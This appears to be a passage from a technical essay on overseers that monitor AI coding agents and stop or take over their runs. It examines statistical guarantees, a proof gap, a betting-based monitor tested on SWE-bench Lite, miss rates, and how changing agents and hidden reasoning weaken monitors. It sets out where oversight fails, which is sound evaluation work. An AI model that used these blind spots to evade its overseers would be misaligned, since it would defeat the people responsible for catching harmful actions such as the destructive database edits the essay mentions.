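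Convergence with that learning rate can be very slow. Suppose a state earns nothing and always leads back to itself, so its true value is 0, and the learner starts with an estimate of 1. With γ = 0.99, the nth update lowers the estimate by a fraction 0.01/n. After a million updates, the estimate is still about 0.87. Larger learning rates work faster, but the theorem gives no error bound for any finite amount of training, so it can't supply the ε that the decision bound needs. DESTA departs further from its theorem, because it uses a separately trained network in place of the intervention rule that the theorem covers.

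### Large errors in rare states

With too many states for a table of values, a learner has to generalise from the states it has seen. The simplest way is to describe each state by a few features, such as the number of recent errors and failing tests, and to estimate its value as a weighted sum of them. For this method, Mguni and colleagues state the bound

$$\|\Phi r^*-Q^*\|\;\le\;\frac{1}{\sqrt{1-\gamma^2}}\;\|\Pi Q^*-Q^*\|.$$

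Here Q\* is the true value, Φr\* is the learned estimate, and ΠQ\* is the weighted sum of the features closest to Q\*. At γ = 0.99, the factor is about 7.1, so if the best weighted sum has an error of 0.1, the learned one has an error of at most 0.71. Mguni and colleagues state the same bound for DESTA.

The double bars stand for a root-mean-square error, weighted by how often the process visits each state. Suppose the estimates are exact except for an error of 100 in states that come up once in 10,000 steps. The mean square error is 100²/10,000 = 1, so the root-mean-square error is only 1. Similarly, an overall error of 0.71 could come from an error of 71 in those states.

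Catastrophes tend to happen in rarely visited states. A coding agent may only occasionally hold credentials for a live database while working from a mistaken path, and that is when a takeover is most valuable. A large error in the overseer's estimate there could make it leave the agent in control, yet hardly affect the average error. A good overseer makes the average even less informative, because taking over early keeps the project out of dangerous states, so they count for less in the average.

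The decision bound doesn't help either, because it depends on the largest error in any state, and this bound limits only the average error. A team can partly make up for this by testing dangerous states separately, with as many examples as it uses for ordinary ones.

There is also a gap in the LICRA proof. One step asserts that

$$\|\mathcal{M}Q-\hat Q\|\le\gamma\,\|Q-\hat Q\|$$

for any two functions Q and Q̂, where MQ is the value of intervening now. If Q̂ is the same function as Q, the right side is zero, so MQ would have to equal Q whatever Q was. That is false in general. The proof could do without this step for optimal stopping, but not for impulse control, where the payoff for acting depends on the values being learned. The bound may hold under further conditions, but this argument doesn't establish it.

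### A bet against the agent

An overseer can also limit how often it interrupts runs that would have succeeded, without using value estimates. In *Learn then Bet*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) train a monitor to flag suspicious steps and use the accumulated flags to decide whether to intervene. Successful runs also contain flagged steps, so a single flag is weak evidence that a run will fail.

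They accumulate the evidence by means of an imaginary bet. A gambler starts with 1 and bets at every step that the monitor will raise a flag. Let Xₛ be 1 if the monitor flags step s and 0 if it doesn't, let p be the highest flag rate expected in a good run, and let λ set the size of the bet. After t steps, the gambler has

$$E_t=\prod_{s=1}^{t}\frac{e^{\lambda X_s}}{1-p+p\,e^{\lambda}}.$$

If the chance of a flag is p, each factor averages 1, so the bet is fair. If the chance is lower, the gambler loses money on average. The overseer intervenes when the gambler's wealth reaches 1/α, which is 20 for α = 0.05.

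This limits false interventions. Suppose wealth reaches 20 in a fraction q of good runs. A gambler who always stopped at that point would have an average wealth of at least 20q. No stopping rule can raise the average above 1 in a fair or losing game, so q is at most 5%. This limit covers the whole run, however often the overseer checks. By contrast, an alarm with a 5% false-alarm rate at each of 100 independent checks would interrupt 99.4% of good runs.

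The cap of α depends on good runs having a flag rate of at most p. Chen and colleagues allow a fraction ε₀ of these runs to exceed p, which raises the cap to α + ε₀. They also choose the flagging rules and p from a limited number of past runs, so the full theorem adds terms for the errors this can introduce.

#### What a computer has checked

Chen and colleagues checked their proofs in Lean 4, a programming language for formal mathematics. They reviewed the formal versions of their definitions and theorems, and AI wrote the formal proofs. Another program then confirmed that those proofs neither weakened the claims nor added assumptions. The results therefore follow from the assumptions, but Lean can't check whether those assumptions hold for a particular agent.

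One assumption is *exchangeability* within each class of run, which means that shuffling past and future successes would not change their joint probabilities, and the same holds for failures. The other is *stability*, which means that exchanging or removing training runs usually has little effect on the monitor's expected flag rates. The theorem includes three constants for how far stability fails, which a team with a single set of training runs cannot easily measure.

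#### The experiment

Chen and colleagues tested the method on SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 real software problems, with a coding agent built on a small language model, Ministral 3 8B. They used 180 runs for learning and 120 for evaluation. An algorithm searched 5,356 possible warning signs and chose seven rules, any of which could flag a step. One rule flags a step if at least eight of the last 50 actions repeated an earlier action and failed.

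They set α to 0.01, so the overseer intervened when the evidence reached 100. Intervening meant stopping the run.

| Runs | Failures stopped | Successes stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Used for learning | 46 of 146 (32%) | 1 of 34 (3%) |
| New | 29 of 98 (30%) | 3 of 22 (14%) |

On the new runs, stopping early reduced token use by 34% (tokens are the units of text that a model reads and writes). The success rate was 21.6% among the runs that the overseer let finish, compared with 18.3% for all runs without stopping. But the number of successes fell from 22 to 19, because stopping can't make a failing run succeed and the overseer stopped three runs that would have succeeded.

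The observed false-alarm rate of 14% doesn't contradict the theorem. Chen and colleagues set ε₀ to 10%, so the cap is 11% even before adding the terms for learning. Three or more false alarms among 22 successes would happen about 44% of the time if the true rate were 11%, but about 0.1% of the time if it were 1%, the value of α. Reading α alone as the false-alarm rate would therefore be a mistake.

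With so few successful runs to learn from, the guarantee is also weak. The simplified formula in the paper gives a cap of at least 36% for 34 training successes at 95% confidence, even with perfect stability. (The exact formula can give a lower figure.)

The evaluation is also too small to show that the monitor picks out failures well. A monitor that stopped 32 of the 120 runs at random would stop three or fewer successes about 10% of the time. The main comparison is with never stopping, so the experiment doesn't show whether a plain step limit would have saved as many tokens.

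Two of the evaluation runs show that the monitor can fail to distinguish success from failure. In one, the agent kept trying to edit text that wasn't in the file, and the run failed. In the other, the agent changed a default file permission, as the task required, and would have succeeded. The monitor flagged every step of both runs, so the overseer had identical evidence for each and stopped both at step 73.

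It couldn't have stopped either of them sooner, because even an unbroken series of flags takes 73 steps to bring the evidence to 100. With the chosen settings, each flag raises the evidence by 6.5% and each step without one lowers it by 23%, which cancels about four flags. Raising α to 0.05 and adjusting the bet to match would still make step 58 the earliest possible stop. This suits an overseer meant to save money on hopeless runs, but it offers no protection against an agent that deletes a database at step 10.

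### How many failures does it miss?

A cap on false alarms doesn't limit how many failures the overseer misses. For example, an overseer that never intervenes has no false alarms but misses every failure. In the experiment, the monitor missed 69 of 98 failures, or 70%.

Chen and colleagues also prove an upper bound on missed failures, but their settings allow 60% of failing runs to fall outside it. For the 146 training failures, the simplified formula gives an upper bound of at least 73% on the miss rate, so at best it guarantees that the overseer catches about a quarter of failures. Lowering α, the limit on false alarms, weakens this guarantee. As α approaches zero, the required evidence grows without limit and the guarantee disappears.

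Testing can provide a separate limit. Suppose a team runs an overseer on 3,000 independent failures and it catches all of them. If its true miss rate were 1 in 1,000, the chance of this result would be

$$0.999^{3000}\approx0.05,$$

so the team can be 95% confident that the miss rate is below about 1 in 1,000. In general, n failures without a miss give a limit of about 3/n. A single miss in 3,000 raises the limit to about 1.6 in 1,000.

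A good overseer may well fail such a test. It has a 95% chance of catching all 3,000 only if its true miss rate is about 1 in 58,000 or lower. A miss rate of 1 in 1,000 may still be too high in practice. If a company's agents carry out 10,000 tasks a day and 1% of them go wrong, an overseer with that miss rate lets through one failure every ten days on average.

Independence is also hard to achieve. A team might write 30 scenarios and generate 100 variants of each. If the overseer reacts the same way to every variant of a scenario, the team has effectively run only 30 tests, and the limit is 9.5% instead of 0.1%.

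The test failures also have to come from the same distribution as those the overseer will face. An agent that goes wrong once in 1,000 tasks needs about 3 million tasks to produce 3,000 natural failures, so most teams would have to provoke failures or write them by hand. The limit then applies only to failures like these. Suppose they represent 99% of the failures that happen in use, and the overseer misses all of the other 1%. The overall miss rate could then be as high as 1.1%, 11 times the limit from the test.

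### When the agent changes

A new version of the agent can break a guarantee even if the new version works better. One of the seven rules that Chen and colleagues' algorithm chose flags a step if the agent had made fewer than three edits as of eight steps before it. Suppose a more careful agent spends so long reading the code that it makes its third edit only after step 65. The monitor would flag each of its first 73 steps, and the overseer would stop it at step 73 whatever else it had done. A person can spot this problem in advance because the rules are written in plain terms. If the monitor were a neural network, the team might discover the problem only by looking at the runs that had been stopped.

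Exchangeability excludes such changes, but it allows the *proportion* of failures to change, since the theorem treats successes and failures separately. If harder tasks make an agent fail twice as often, the cap on false alarms still holds as long as the agent's successes look like earlier ones.

Regret bounds also weaken when the agent changes. Suppose an algorithm's total regret after T steps is at most C√T for some constant C, and the team replaces the agent every N steps and starts learning again. There are T/N versions, each with a regret of at most C√N, so the total is at most

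$$\frac{T}{N}\,C\sqrt N=\frac{C\,T}{\sqrt N}.$$

This grows in proportion to T, so the bound on the average loss per step now stays at C/√N instead of shrinking towards zero. Information that carries over from one version to the next could reduce the loss, but the bound doesn't account for it.

Newer agents may also be harder to monitor. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's interpretability team is concerned that monitors that read only a model's outputs and written reasoning will become less effective. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol's. A monitor's miss rate measured on one model's written reasoning therefore may not hold for that model's successor.

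### Overridden runs hide their outcomes

When the overseer stops a run, nobody learns how that run would have ended. This makes it hard for a team to keep its guarantees up to date by measuring error rates while the overseer is in use. Chen and colleagues know that 3 of their 32 interventions were mistakes only because they had complete recordings of all 120 runs without any intervention.

With the overseer switched on, the data would have contained 88 finished runs, 19 of them successful, and 32 stopped runs with unknown outcomes. The overseer had stopped none of the 19 known successes, so its false-alarm rate would have appeared to be zero. Counting every stopped run as a failure would have made all 32 alarms look correct, although three were false. A new monitor trained on those labels would learn to repeat the three mistakes.

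One remedy is to ignore a random tenth of the alarms, let those runs finish, and count each of them ten times when estimating the error rate. This is slow, since a team would need about 1,000 alarms to learn 100 outcomes. It is also unacceptable when the agent may be about to destroy something. In such cases, if the task allows copying, the team can copy the run when the alarm goes off and let the copy continue in an isolated environment.

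If an agent leaves a fault that neither the overseer nor anyone else notices, the team may record the run as a success and count the overseer as correct for not intervening. The 3,000-failure test avoids this only if the testers know about every failure they planted.

### Reading the agent's internal activity

Monitors that inspect a model's internal activity may catch problems that don't appear in its written reasoning. Lindsey argues that the concern about outputs and written reasoning makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy these monitors. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) describes many monitoring techniques as new, and their effectiveness and limits as poorly understood.

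An unreliable monitor can still reduce risk as one of several defences. If one monitor misses 10% of failures and another misses 20%, and their misses are independent, only 2% of failures get past both. But if the second monitor catches nothing that the first one missed, 10% still get through. The separate miss rates don't show how often both monitors miss the same failure, so a team has to measure this by testing both on the same set of failures.
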